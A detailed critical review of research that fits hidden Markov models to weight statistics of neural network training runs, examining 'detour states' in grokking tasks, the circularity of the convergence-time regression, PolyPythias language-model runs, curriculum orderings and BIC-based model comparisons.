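On the modular addition map, runs that passed through extra states before reaching state 3 converged later than runs that went straight there. Hu and colleagues call these extra states detours and propose a regression to find them on any training map. The regression fits very well wherever the map branches, but much of that fit comes from arithmetic and would appear even if no state slowed a run.

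### The definition

A latent state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- Its coefficient is positive in a linear regression that predicts convergence time from the bag of states.

The bag of states is the share of a run's checkpoints spent in each latent state, ignoring their order. A run with 20 checkpoints in state A, 30 in B and 50 in C has the bag (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If P(k) is the share in state k, the regression finds the coefficients b that bring the right-hand side closest to the left over all runs:

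convergence time ≈ b₁ · P(1) + b₂ · P(2) + … + b_K · P(K)

The regression can be fitted with or without a constant, and the choice matters. For each task, Hu and colleagues define convergence as reaching an accuracy slightly below the best that networks achieve. The shares cover the whole run, including the checkpoints after convergence, so the regression can explain a delay only after the run is over. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting, although in their conclusion they call their representations "predictive of key metrics like convergence time".

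In the first version of the paper, the first condition was only that some runs "do not visit the state". The final wording is better because a run that got stuck and never converged no longer counts as evidence that a later state is optional. However, it is less clear about a run that converges first and visits the state afterwards. Taken literally, it makes that state optional, even on a linear map. But Hu and colleagues write that linear maps have no detour states because every run visits every state, so they still seem to apply the older wording in practice.

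### Results for six set-ups

| Set-up | Accuracy threshold | R² | p-value | Dissimilarity | Map | Detour states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 90% | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 | Forked | 2 and 5 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 90% | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 | Linear | None |
| Sparse parities | 90% | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 | Forked | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 | Linear | None |
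| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 40% | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 | Forked | 1 |
| MNIST | 97% | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 | Linear | None |

R² is the share of the variation in convergence time that the regression explains. The p-value comes from a test of whether the bag of states predicts convergence time better than a constant. Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting the coefficients only when this test is significant.

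The regression explains over 90% of the variation in convergence time on all three forked maps and almost none on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The CIFAR-100 shares explain 9.4%, and with 40 runs and five states, shares unrelated to convergence time would explain about 10% on average. For MNIST, the workshop poster by Hu and colleagues gives an R² of 0.154 instead of 0.049, but that isn't significant either (p = 0.315).

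Stabilised modular addition is an intermediate case. Every run follows the same sequence of states, so no state is optional, but the shares still explain half the variation, which means a run can be late without taking a detour.

Some detour states are visited by most runs, despite the name. In modular addition, 38 of the 40 runs visit state 2, while four visit state 5. In sparse parities, state 0 counts as optional only because one run skipped it.

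### Dissimilarity and the distance between states

Hu and colleagues measure how much the runs of one task differ by comparing the bags of states of every pair of runs and averaging the distances:

dissimilarity = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ W(pᵢ, pⱼ), with j going up to i

Here pᵢ is the bag of run i and N is the number of runs, so 40 runs make 780 pairs. The sum also includes each run's distance to itself, which is zero. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. Calculating it requires a distance between every two states, which Hu and colleagues don't specify.

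The simplest choice is to put every pair of different states at distance 1. W is then the share of checkpoints that one would have to relabel to make the two bags equal, so it can't exceed 1. Another choice is the difference between the states' numbers, which puts state 0 four times as far from state 4 as from state 1. This is easy to compute but makes little sense, because the numbers are arbitrary. Suppose two runs both spend 60% of their checkpoints in state A, but one spends the rest in B and the other in C. W is 0.4 if B and C have neighbouring numbers and 0.8 if their numbers are two apart.

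The average distance of 0.806 between runs on destabilised CIFAR-100 suggests that Hu and colleagues used the state numbers to compute distances between runs. With state numbers, distances on a five-state map can reach 4, so 0.806 is unremarkable. If all states were one unit apart, it would be very high. On the CIFAR-100 map, 29 runs leave the starting state by one edge and 12 by the other, so probably 28 runs used only the first edge. Even if every other pair of runs had nothing in common, pairs among those 28 would have to differ by 0.60 on average, although they all start in the same state and leave it the same way. This isn't conclusive, because later forks in the map could also have made the 28 runs differ that much.

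Measuring distance by state numbers makes each distance between one and K − 1 times what it would be if all states were equally far apart. The contrast between the two CIFAR-100 set-ups would remain even in the worst case, since 0.806/4 = 0.20 is still seven times 0.028. The contrast between sparse parities (0.183) and MNIST (0.063) might disappear. The distance between the states' mean metric values would be a better measure, because nearly identical states would then count as close.

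### Why a high R² is partly automatic

Suppose three runs have 100 checkpoints each and converge at checkpoints 20, 40 and 60. Each run spends its first 20 checkpoints in state A and enters its final state, C, when it converges. In between, the runs spend 0, 20 and 40 checkpoints in an optional state B.

| Run | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 20 |
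| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60 |

Convergence time is exactly 100 times the combined share of states A and B, so R² is 1. Run 1 skips B and converges before the other two runs, so B looks like a detour state.

One possible reason is that B slows training, and run 3 would have converged at checkpoint 20 if it had skipped B. Another is that run 3 started from unlucky weights and needed 60 checkpoints to find a general solution whatever its metrics did. During that search, its metrics happened to be at a level that the HMM labels B. Changing the metrics would then change the label but not the delay. Both explanations produce the same table and the same perfect regression fit. Any scheme that gives checkpoints before convergence different labels from those after it will have an R² of 1, because the time before convergence is the convergence time.

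The high R² for modular addition is still informative because the HMM had no access to accuracy. Its state boundaries could have been unrelated to generalisation, as they seem to be on CIFAR-100, but the regression implies that runs leave a particular group of states at about the time they generalise. An R² of 0.977 means the typical error is 15% of the standard deviation of the convergence times, or roughly 120 to 150 epochs when the average run takes about 3,140. This is the closest the paper comes to directly measuring how well the states line up with generalisation.

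It is unclear how much the time spent in each state adds to knowing the route, because the ± figures for the three modular addition routes could be standard deviations or standard errors. The first edge out of state 1 explains about 97% of the variation if they are standard deviations and about 65% if they are standard errors. In the second case, the rest of the fit comes from how long runs stay in each state.

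### What a positive coefficient means

In the example, the share in A never varies, so three runs aren't enough to determine all the coefficients. A fourth run with 30 checkpoints in A, 10 in B and 60 in C, converging at checkpoint 40, settles the matter if there is no constant. The only coefficients that fit are then 100 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C. With a constant, many sets fit equally well:

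| Constant | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Coefficient of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| 120 | −20 | −20 | −120 |

All three rows give the same predictions. A run's shares add up to one, so lowering every coefficient by 50 lowers every prediction by 50, and adding a constant of 50 cancels the change. B meets the second condition for a detour state in the first two rows but not in the last. Only the differences between coefficients are the same in all three rows.

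Without a constant, the coefficients are unique, but their signs mean little because each coefficient is the predicted convergence time of a run that spends every checkpoint in the corresponding state. Convergence times are positive, so most coefficients will be too.

Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used a constant, and the documented functions of their visualizing-training package fit HMMs and describe transitions but don't include the regression. The coefficients themselves are the best evidence:

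| State | Modular addition | Sparse parities | CIFAR-100, destabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.77 (detour) | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1.20 (detour) |
| 2 | 1.19 (detour) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.95 (detour) | 1.13 | (no such state) |

In modular addition, the three states that runs visit before reaching state 3 have coefficients near 1, and the other three have coefficients near 0. The arithmetic of the example gives these values if the fit has no constant and convergence time is measured as a fraction of the recorded run. With a constant, software usually picks the smallest coefficients that fit, which would be around 0.5 for the early states and −0.5 for the others. So Hu and colleagues very probably left the constant out.

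If so, the second condition excludes almost no states. Five of the six coefficients for sparse parities are positive, as are all five for destabilised CIFAR-100. On the poster, four of the six for MNIST are positive, although that regression has no predictive power. In practice, a state is a detour if some runs skip it and others spend time in it before converging.

A fairer test would compare a state's coefficient with those of the states where a run might otherwise have spent that time. In sparse parities, moving 10% of a run from state 5 to state 0 brings the predicted convergence forward by 3.6% of the run's length, so by this test the detour, state 0, is faster than state 5. In modular addition, state 5 has nearly the same coefficient as state 1, the starting state. Only state 2 looks slower. Moving 10% of a run there from state 1 delays the predicted convergence by 2.1% of the run's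 length. Hu and colleagues report no standard errors for the coefficients, so even that difference could be noise.

The regression is circular because it predicts a time from shares of time. Hu and colleagues suggest using the same regression to predict other outcomes, such as a model's gender bias, and van der Wal and colleagues used it to predict the final performance of language models. Neither outcome is a duration, so a good fit would not result from this circularity.

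### Adding and removing forks

Hu and colleagues also changed the training setup to test whether they could remove forks from one map and add them to another. For modular addition, they put back the layer normalisation that Neel Nanda and colleagues had removed, and cut the batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. Training converged about 30 times faster, and the fork disappeared. The new map is linear, with three states. The networks memorise in state 0, generalise in state 2, and finish in state 1.

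The caption of that map credits layer normalisation and "a lower learning rate". The main text and the list of settings both give the smaller batch size instead of a lower learning rate, and the list mentions no change to the learning rate of 0.001. The caption probably contains an error left over from the first version.

A smaller batch also means more updates per epoch: with 3,831 training examples, 15 instead of two. The convergence times on the original map are in epochs. If the speed-up is also measured in epochs, the average run went from about 3,140 epochs to about 105, a factor of 30. In updates, it went from about 6,290 to 1,570, a factor of four. Most of the speed-up would then come from fitting more updates into each epoch.

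For CIFAR-100, they removed two parts of ResNet18 that make training smoother. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the averages of the current batch. The other was residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Some networks then stagnated for many updates before they learned anything useful, and the linear map became a forked one:

| Edge out of the starting state | Runs | Mean convergence step | Changes in the weights |
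|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 29 | 3,530 ± 460 | Norms and average singular value fall slightly, L1/L2 falls sharply |
| 3 → 1 | 12 | 7,260 ± 3,010 | L2 rises by 0.74, average singular value by 0.67, L1 by 0.63 |

At a batch size of 256, these times are about 18 and 37 epochs. They can't be compared with the ordinary network's times, because Hu and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold from 60% to 40%.

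Again, the conclusion depends on whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the gap of 3,730 steps is more than four times its standard error, and the runs that took the second edge were clearly slower. If they are standard errors, the gap is only 1.2 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. The high R² doesn't settle this, because it would be high in both cases.

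### What the interventions establish

The two experiments are good evidence that sensitivity to the seed depends on the training set-up and not only on the task. Training on the same sums can produce a forked map or a linear one, and so can training on the same photographs. The experiments don't support Hu and colleagues' further conclusion that generalisation "can be sped up by avoiding detour states".

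Layer normalisation and smaller batches could have made the networks learn faster and also made the seeds behave alike, without either effect causing the other. Hu and colleagues also had to fit a new HMM to the new runs. The original map has six states and the new one has three, with different means, so state 2 on one map does not correspond to state 2 on the other. We therefore can't check whether the stabilised runs avoided the old detour states. The new map has no detour states because it is linear, and detour states are defined in a way that rules them out on a linear map.

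Skipping the detour states would also explain only a small part of the speed-up from stabilisation. In the original set-up, the two runs that skipped both states still took 1,810 epochs on average, about 1.7 times faster than the average run, while the stabilised runs were about 30 times faster. Even that 1.7-fold advantage may not be entirely due to skipping the detours.

Hu and colleagues conjecture that grokking comes from a sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights change the loss a lot. Earlier work had found that normalisation layers and small batches both lead to smoother regions. The conjecture is plausible, but Hu and colleagues changed both settings at once and did not measure sharpness. Ersoy and Wiesner's noisy-escape account would also predict a speed-up from smaller batches.

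The first version of the paper concluded that stability across seeds was "empirically linked to generalization" and might help in choosing between models. The final version dropped this from its conclusion, but Hu and colleagues still suggest that researchers could judge a set-up by how much a few seeds differ early in training, instead of waiting for the final accuracy. That could save a lot of computing, but a few seeds may not be enough. Six of the 40 modular addition runs left the usual route. At that rate, five seeds would all follow the usual route 44% of the time, and the set-up would look stable.

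### Tests that could show a delay

A first improvement would be to use only the states a run has visited by some early point. In modular addition, this could be epoch 1,500, which is before the fastest group's average convergence time. A researcher would standardise the metrics with values from earlier, finished runs, label each checkpoint without using later ones, and predict the convergence times of runs not used in the fitting. The arithmetic that makes the present R² high would no longer apply. The fair comparison is a regression on the raw metrics at epoch 1,500. If that regression predicts convergence times equally well, the states add nothing to the forecast.

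Even a good forecast wouldn't show that a state causes a delay, since unlucky initial weights could cause both. Copying a network during training, as Truong did, would remove that explanation. The researcher would save a run shortly before it leaves state 1, then continue training many copies, each with a different order of the data. If some copies go through state 2 and others skip it, the researcher can compare how long the two groups take. If all the copies take the same route, it was settled before the checkpoint, and the experiment can start again from an earlier one. Copying also takes less compute than training new seeds until enough of them skip state 2. Only two of 40 seeds did, so collecting 20 such runs would take about 400 seeds.

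The copies would still differ in more than their latent states, so the most direct test is to control which route the runs take. The researcher would adjust the weights of a random half of the runs during training so that their metrics follow the fast route, and make adjustments of the same size to the other half that keep them on the ordinary route. The adjustments would probably have to continue throughout training, because the single rescaling that Truong and colleagues tried hardly changed the time to generalise. Unlike in the stabilised runs, the network, the batch size and the fitted HMM would all stay the same. If the first group skips state 2 but converges no sooner, the state is only a marker of slow runs. If it does converge sooner, the adjustment itself might be responsible, for example because it lowers the weight norm. The researcher would then have to move runs out of state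 2 in other ways, such as changing the spread of the singular values while keeping the norm fixed, and see whether they speed up as well.

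## Comparing language model pretraining runs

In grokking runs, the obvious outcome to explain is when the network generalises, but language model pretraining usually has no such moment. The network makes one pass through a huge body of text, and its loss curve looks much the same whatever the seed. A training map would be useful if it separated runs whose loss curves look alike but whose finished models differ, or if it showed early that a run was going wrong.

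### Two routes through MultiBERTs

In 2023, Hu and colleagues fitted an HMM to the five MultiBERTs runs, in which a network learns to fill in words missing from a text. After state 2, two runs move to state 0 and three move to state 3. The split comes from the mean weight, which follows two different paths but ends near 0.000037 in all five runs. The training loss falls at about the same rate in every run.

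The paper is inconsistent about which way the mean weight moves on each route. According to the map's caption, the mean weight at first falls in the two runs that go to state 0 and rises in the other three. According to the text, it rises in those two runs through states 2 and 0 and falls later, in state 4, while the other three do the opposite. Both accounts divide the runs into the same groups of two and three.

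The difference is also tiny, since BERT's weights start with a typical size of 0.02, more than 500 times the final mean. After standardisation, though, a drift of a few hundred-thousandths in the mean weight can affect the hidden states as much as a large change in the norm.

Thibault Sellam and colleagues, who trained the MultiBERTs, found that the finished networks differ considerably in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two routes may indicate such differences, but they did not test this. Five runs could hardly have settled the question. Even if the two runs on one route were the two most biased, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two runs out of five.

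### The PolyPythias runs

PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), with 7,700 checkpoints in all. Every run trains on the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents (a token is a word or part of one), in batches of about two million tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine of the ten runs at each size and took the tenth from the earlier Pythia collection. They fitted a separate five-state HMM to the runs at each size, using the 14 metrics of Hu and colleagues.

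The script van der Wal and colleagues published to compute the metrics calculates L2 as the average of the individual matrices' norms. According to a comment in the script, this part comes from the original code of Hu and colleagues, so the formula in their paper was indeed a misprint. For a matrix that isn't square, the script computes the trace as the sum of the entries on the main diagonal.

The script also skips normalisation layers and every parameter whose name begins with "embed". In Pythia networks this excludes at least the output head, the matrix that turns the network's final internal signal into a score for each possible next token. In the smallest network, the output head and the input embedding each have 50,304 by 128 weights, which together make up 12.9 million of the network's 14.1 million. If the script skips both, the metrics cover about 8% of the weights in the smallest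 network and 75% in the largest.

### Mostly linear maps

In the paper's May 2025 revision, 48 of the 50 runs follow a linear map, going through states 0 to 4 in order. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which each change of state occurs, and its spread across seeds.

| Size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
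| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the four smaller model sizes, runs with different seeds change state within a few thousand steps of one another, and the changes after the first are fairly evenly spaced, as they would be if the metrics simply drifted. The paper's text places the second and third changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its table places them between 18,000 and 73,000. The table is more likely right, because the discussion section also places both changes in the phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

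A linear map shows that the runs' weight statistics followed the same course, but the networks can still differ a lot in what they learned. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models trained from different seeds gave to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the networks were probably all making the same poor guesses, and then settled at about 0.5. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer to about 62% of the questions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that small models trained from different seeds never converge again late in training, although larger ones do.

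The spread in the 410M row is odd. According to a note to the table, the figures leave out the two abnormal runs, seeds 3 and 4. But because step numbers can't be negative, eight runs with an average of 18,000 and a spread of 22,600 must include at least one that stayed in state 0 until after step 42,000. If the note is correct, a third run was far behind the others, which the linear map doesn't show because it doesn't record time. If the note is wrong, the two abnormal runs could account for the spread. The text supports both readings, since it attributes the variability to the abnormal runs but adds that the 410M size is less consistent even without them.

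### The two abnormal runs

Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model deviate from the usual state path. They enter state 2 too early and never reach state 3. The table lists the three most influential metrics on the edges that distinguish these runs from the others, and gives the differences between state means in standard deviations.

| Edge | Runs that take it | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | Normal runs only | Median bias ↓0.44, L2 ↓0.42, σ(w) ↓0.50 |
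| 2 → 4 | Abnormal runs only | λmax ↑1.41, σ(b) ↑1.79, σ(λ) ↑1.71 |
| 4 → 0 | Abnormal runs only | L1/L2 ↑2.76, σ(b) ↓2.43, σ(λ) ↓2.99 |
| 4 → 1 | Abnormal runs only | L1/L2 ↑2.20, σ(λ) ↓2.21, λmax ↓1.94 |

Normal runs enter state 4, their final state, at about step 114,000. The abnormal runs jump to state 4 from state 2, so their largest singular values and the spread of their singular values rise to levels that normal runs reach only near the end of training. Both measures then collapse to values typical of states 0 and 1, the start of training, and accuracy drops sharply at the same time.

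Van der Wal and colleagues call these returns to an earlier state "forks", a word Hu and colleagues used for a split between runs. The 410M map has both, since runs split at state 2 and the abnormal ones later return to an earlier state. A left-to-right HMM could not have represented the collapse because it forbids such returns.

The labels also help show how the metrics were standardised. Compared with state 4, σ(λ) is 2.99 lower in state 0, 2.21 lower in state 1 and 1.71 lower in state 2. Normal runs visit the states in that order, so their σ(λ) climbs during training. Pooled standardisation is more likely than standardisation at each checkpoint, which would remove a climb shared by the runs. The small falls on the edge from 2 to 3 fit either procedure.

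Van der Wal and colleagues liken the collapse to a pattern that Nathan Godey and colleagues described in small language models, where the singular values first become more uniform and then abruptly degenerate. The resemblance is rather loose, because in the abnormal runs the variance of the singular values first rises, which normally means they are becoming less uniform, and then falls. Another difference is that Godey and colleagues were describing the output head, which the HMM's metrics leave out.

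It's unclear whether networks of this size are more prone to such failures. None of the 40 smaller runs was abnormal, but two abnormal runs chosen at random from the 50 would be the same size 18% of the time (9/49). The cause is also unknown, because each seed changes both the initial weights and the data. Hugging Face, which hosts the checkpoints, has some extra 160M runs that differ from the original only in their initial weights. Comparing them with the main runs could separate the two influences, but only at a size where no run failed.

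### Predicting final accuracy

Van der Wal and colleagues then tested whether a run's map predicts how well the finished network performs. They measured accuracy on two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and SciQ), one set of questions on physical common sense (Piqa) and one test of predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). They standardised each accuracy across the ten runs of each size and averaged the four results into one score per run. They then used a regression to predict this score from the run's bag of states.

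With only ten runs, the shares could explain much of the variation in accuracy by chance. Four of the five shares can vary freely, and four inputs unrelated to accuracy would explain 4/9, or 44%, of its variation on average. The R² values for the four smaller sizes, from 14M to 160M, were 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03. If the scores are roughly normal, unrelated shares would give an R² of at least 0.75 about 9% of the time and at least 0.64 about 20% of the time, so none of these results is convincing.

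The 410M size has an R² of 0.99, which unrelated shares would almost never reach under the same assumption. But the assumption fails badly there because one run is so far from the rest. The paper prints ten numbers for this regression, one per seed, and calls them coefficients. A regression on five states has five coefficients, one per state. The ten numbers add up to zero, and their average square divided by the variance of the scores comes within 0.01 of the R². They are almost certainly the fitted scores, meaning the accuracy that the regression assigns to each run. The same is true of the regressions that use HMMs from other sizes:

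| HMM fitted to | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Other eight runs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | −1.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 31M | −0.56 | −2.78 | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70M | −0.60 | −2.75 | 0.19 to 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 160M | −0.58 | −2.74 | 0.25 to 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 410M | −0.57 | −2.80 | 0.29 to 0.49 | 0.99 |

Most of the fit comes from seed 4. A regression whose only input was whether a run is seed 4 would have an R² of about 0.89. Adding a second input for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98, even though neither input distinguishes among the other eight runs. The bag of states therefore adds almost nothing beyond identifying these two unusual runs.

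If the maps were unrelated to accuracy, the two runs with unusual maps would also be the two with the lowest accuracy about 2% of the time, because ten runs form 45 possible pairs. That is decent evidence that the abnormal path goes with a worse model. It doesn't show that smaller differences between maps predict smaller differences in accuracy, and there is little sign of this at the other sizes.

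The paper also reports the variance of the averaged scores, which is 0.98 at 410M and between 0.58 and 0.84 at the other sizes. Because standardisation had already given every task a variance of 1 at every size, this variance measures how far the four tasks agree on which runs are better. Four uncorrelated tasks would give 0.25, and 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.97. The paper wrongly treats the high value at 410M as a sign that performance varied more at that size.

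Van der Wal and colleagues classed a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of the four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They classed seed 3 as an outlier, but because the tasks agree so closely, it must have been only about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean on all of them. Either the paper applied its rule differently or some of these figures are wrong. The training loss is better evidence that seed 3 was abnormal, because only seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in it.

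### Applying one size's HMM to another

Because running many seeds of a large network takes a lot of computing time, Hu and colleagues suggested testing whether a model of training dynamics fitted to one size of network works on another. Elgaar and Amiri, who trained networks of the same sizes, put a 410M run at about 2,730 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, against 350 hours for a 31M run.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted an HMM to all ten runs of a smaller size and used it to label the checkpoints of the 410M runs. They computed each 410M run's bag of states from these labels and regressed accuracy on it as before. HMMs fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M runs gave an R² of 0.96 or 0.97. The HMM fitted to the 14M runs gave 0.18, lower than state shares unrelated to accuracy would usually give.

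They describe this as "zero-shot" prediction, but only the labelling works without data from the larger size. They fitted the regression to the same ten 410M runs whose accuracy it then predicted, and they also used those runs to calculate the means and standard deviations for the runs' own metrics. A researcher using the method would therefore still have to train ten large networks and measure their accuracy. A stricter test would fit the regression to nine of the runs and predict the tenth. If seed 4 were left out, only seed 3 among the other nine would resemble it.

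The experiment shows that an HMM fitted to smaller networks can give the two abnormal runs a distinctive mix of states. This is a modest success, because the metrics of these runs moved by two or three standard deviations and most ways of dividing up the checkpoints would separate them. The failure of the 14M model is harder to explain. It gives seed 4, the worst run, a fitted score of only −0.21, so its labels must have given that run a nearly ordinary mix of states. One possible reason is that its metrics cover such a small part of the network, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

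An HMM can also detect abnormal runs without regression. The forward algorithm computes the density of a run's metrics under the model, which should be low for a run that behaves unlike the small networks. A researcher could fit the HMM to the small networks' runs and compare a large run's density with those of normal runs, without knowing any run's final accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't try this.

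### How early the map could give a warning

A method that predicted poor final accuracy early would let researchers stop a bad run and save the remaining compute. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this by recomputing the bags of states from only the first part of each run. The regression predicted accuracy reliably only when it had at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which use 84% of the compute.

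However, they also found that the abnormal runs left the usual path long before their accuracy fell. The two findings are compatible because an alarm only has to identify the abnormal runs, while the regression must also place seed 4 far below seed 3 to fit the scores well. A rule that identified both abnormal runs but gave them the same score would make no mistakes as an alarm, yet its R² would be only about 0.72.

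It is harder to tell how much warning the map would have given in practice. The checkpoints for the HMM are 1,000 steps apart, but the accuracy measurements are 10,000 steps apart, so a fall in accuracy could go undetected for up to 10,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted the HMM to finished runs, including the abnormal ones, so the state labels partly reflect data that would not have been available during training.

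A monitoring tool would also have to detect failures better than the training loss, which every researcher already records and which spiked in both abnormal runs. The paper doesn't report whether the early entry into state 2 came before the first spike. A fair test would apply an alarm based on the hidden states and one based on the loss to all fifty runs as if they were still in progress, then compare how early each detects the two failures and how often it goes off in the other 48 runs.

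### Four orderings of the same text

Changing the seed reshuffles the training text, but the mixture stays roughly the same throughout the run. In 2026, Elgaar and Amiri changed the order much more. They cut the Pile into pieces of 2,048 tokens and sorted them from lowest to highest by one of three scores: the average age at which people learn the words, the average frequency of the words, or the variety of the verbs. A fourth ordering was random. The training data differed only in order.

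Elgaar and Amiri fitted one five-state HMM jointly to 14M-parameter networks trained on all four orderings, with three seeds for each. The runs shared the same states and the same moves between them but spent different amounts of time in each state. Networks trained in order of word frequency spent longer in phase P2, and those trained in order of word age or verb variety spent longer in phase P3 before entering the final phase. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that these curricula change how long a network stays in the existing stages of training and what text it is trained on there, but do not create new stages.

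The result is surprising because the orderings were so different. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code near the start, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text near the end. The finished 14M networks also had different abilities. In one grammar test, the network has to pick which of two sentences uses a phrase like "at most" correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The network trained on data in random order scored 62%, and the other three scored between 26% and 36%. Either the weights of a small network go through the same stages whatever it is learning, or the HMM is not sensitive to the difference.

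### Why a joint fit tends to find shared states

Elgaar and Amiri standardised the metrics of each run separately, which removes differences in level and scale between orderings. This is one of three ways the method makes shared states likely.

A joint fit can miss a stage that occurs under only one ordering. BIC chose one number of states for all the runs, and such a stage would appear in only a quarter of the data. It would get a separate state only if that improved the fit there by more than the penalty for another full set of means and covariances. Otherwise it would be merged into the nearest shared state.

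Finally, metrics that drift in one direction will cross any set of boundaries in the same order. Suppose a metric rises in a straight line under one ordering and as the square of the time under another, and the HMM has three states with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. After per-run standardisation, the first run spends about 36%, 29% and 36% of its checkpoints in the three states, and the second spends about 43%, 27% and 31%. Neither run has any stages, but both visit the same states in the same order for different lengths of time, which is the result Elgaar and Amiri report.

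Fitting one HMM to several runs doesn't guarantee that they share states, though. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted one HMM to all ten 410M runs, and two still made state transitions that no other run made. The curriculum result is therefore reasonable evidence against a difference as large as the one between those two runs and the rest, at least in how the standardised metrics change. It is little evidence about smaller differences or differences in the metrics' levels.

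The HMM may also have been unable to detect the most distinctive effect of ordering. Elgaar and Amiri tracked the singular entropy of the output head, which is zero when all its singular values are equal and grows as a few of them dominate. In networks of up to 160 million weights, it rose sharply late in training under the random order and stayed lower under the three curricula. They adapted their metric code from that of Hu and colleagues, who left out the embedding matrices. If their version also skips the output head, as the PolyPythias script does, the HMM was given no metrics from the part of the network where the orderings differed most clearly.

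The existing runs could provide a sharper test of whether the curricula lead through the same stages. A researcher could fit the HMM to two of the three random-order seeds, with pooled standardisation to preserve differences in level, and compute the density of every other run under it. If the stages are the same, the curriculum runs should fit about as well as the third random-order seed. If they fit much worse, the shared map came at least partly from fitting all the orderings together. Repeating the comparison with the output head's singular entropy added to the 14 metrics would show whether the late spike should have its own state.

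## Checking how far the states depend on the metrics

An HMM assigns states based on the metrics it is given, so different metrics from the same checkpoints could put the boundaries between states elsewhere. There is little direct evidence on this. Hu and colleagues tried two simpler models as baselines, and other researchers have looked for training phases in similar networks using quite different measurements.

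### The two baselines

The first baseline was an HMM fitted to the L2 norm alone. Hu and colleagues picked that metric because it was among the most influential in their maps and earlier work had linked it to grokking. The second baseline was k-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints. They chose the number of states for each model by BIC.

| Set-up | HMM, 14 metrics | HMM, L2 only | K-means |
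|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The 14-metric HMM used the fewest states every time. Hu and colleagues consider this an advantage because individual states are less meaningful when there are many. K-means reached 16, the maximum they allowed, in five of the six set-ups, so its optimal number may be higher.

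A low state count is weaker evidence than it looks, because BIC penalizes each extra state more heavily when the HMM includes more metrics. Going from six states to seven adds 15 parameters to an HMM of one metric and 132 to an HMM of 14 metrics with full covariances. With 1,000 checkpoints, the seventh state must raise the log-likelihood by about 52 in the first case and about 456 in the second. If a researcher added 13 columns of random noise to the L2 series, BIC would tend to choose fewer states than for L2 alone, although the noise contains no information about training. The real metrics also give an extra state more to explain, so the larger penalty may not be the only reason for the low counts, but the two effects can't be separated using the table.

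The state counts for L2 are high because an HMM fits a drifting norm as a series of steps, with one state per step, and each extra state adds only about 15 parameters. The fifteen states found on modular addition therefore need not correspond to separate stages of learning.

### Why the BIC values don't settle it

On modular addition, k-means had a BIC of 103,700, far above the negative scores of both HMMs. Hu and colleagues rightly warn against reading the two HMMs' scores literally. That reading would favour L2 alone in both modular addition set-ups and all 14 metrics in the other four.

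BIC can compare models only when they are fitted to the same data, and here one HMM is fitted to one number per checkpoint and the other to fourteen. Over 1,000 checkpoints, before the penalty for extra parameters, adding a metric that is pure standardised noise raises the BIC by about 2,840, while adding a near-copy of an existing metric, with a correlation of 0.99, lowers it by about 1,080. Neither metric adds information about the stages of training. K-means is even harder to compare because it isn't a probability model. Researchers usually give it a likelihood by treating each cluster as a round Gaussian.

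A researcher could compare the two HMMs fairly by scoring both on the L2 values of runs that neither was fitted to. A Gaussian HMM of 14 metrics can be scored on L2 alone by keeping its transition probabilities and taking only the L2 entry from each state's mean and covariance. The scores would show how much detail about the norm the six-state model loses.

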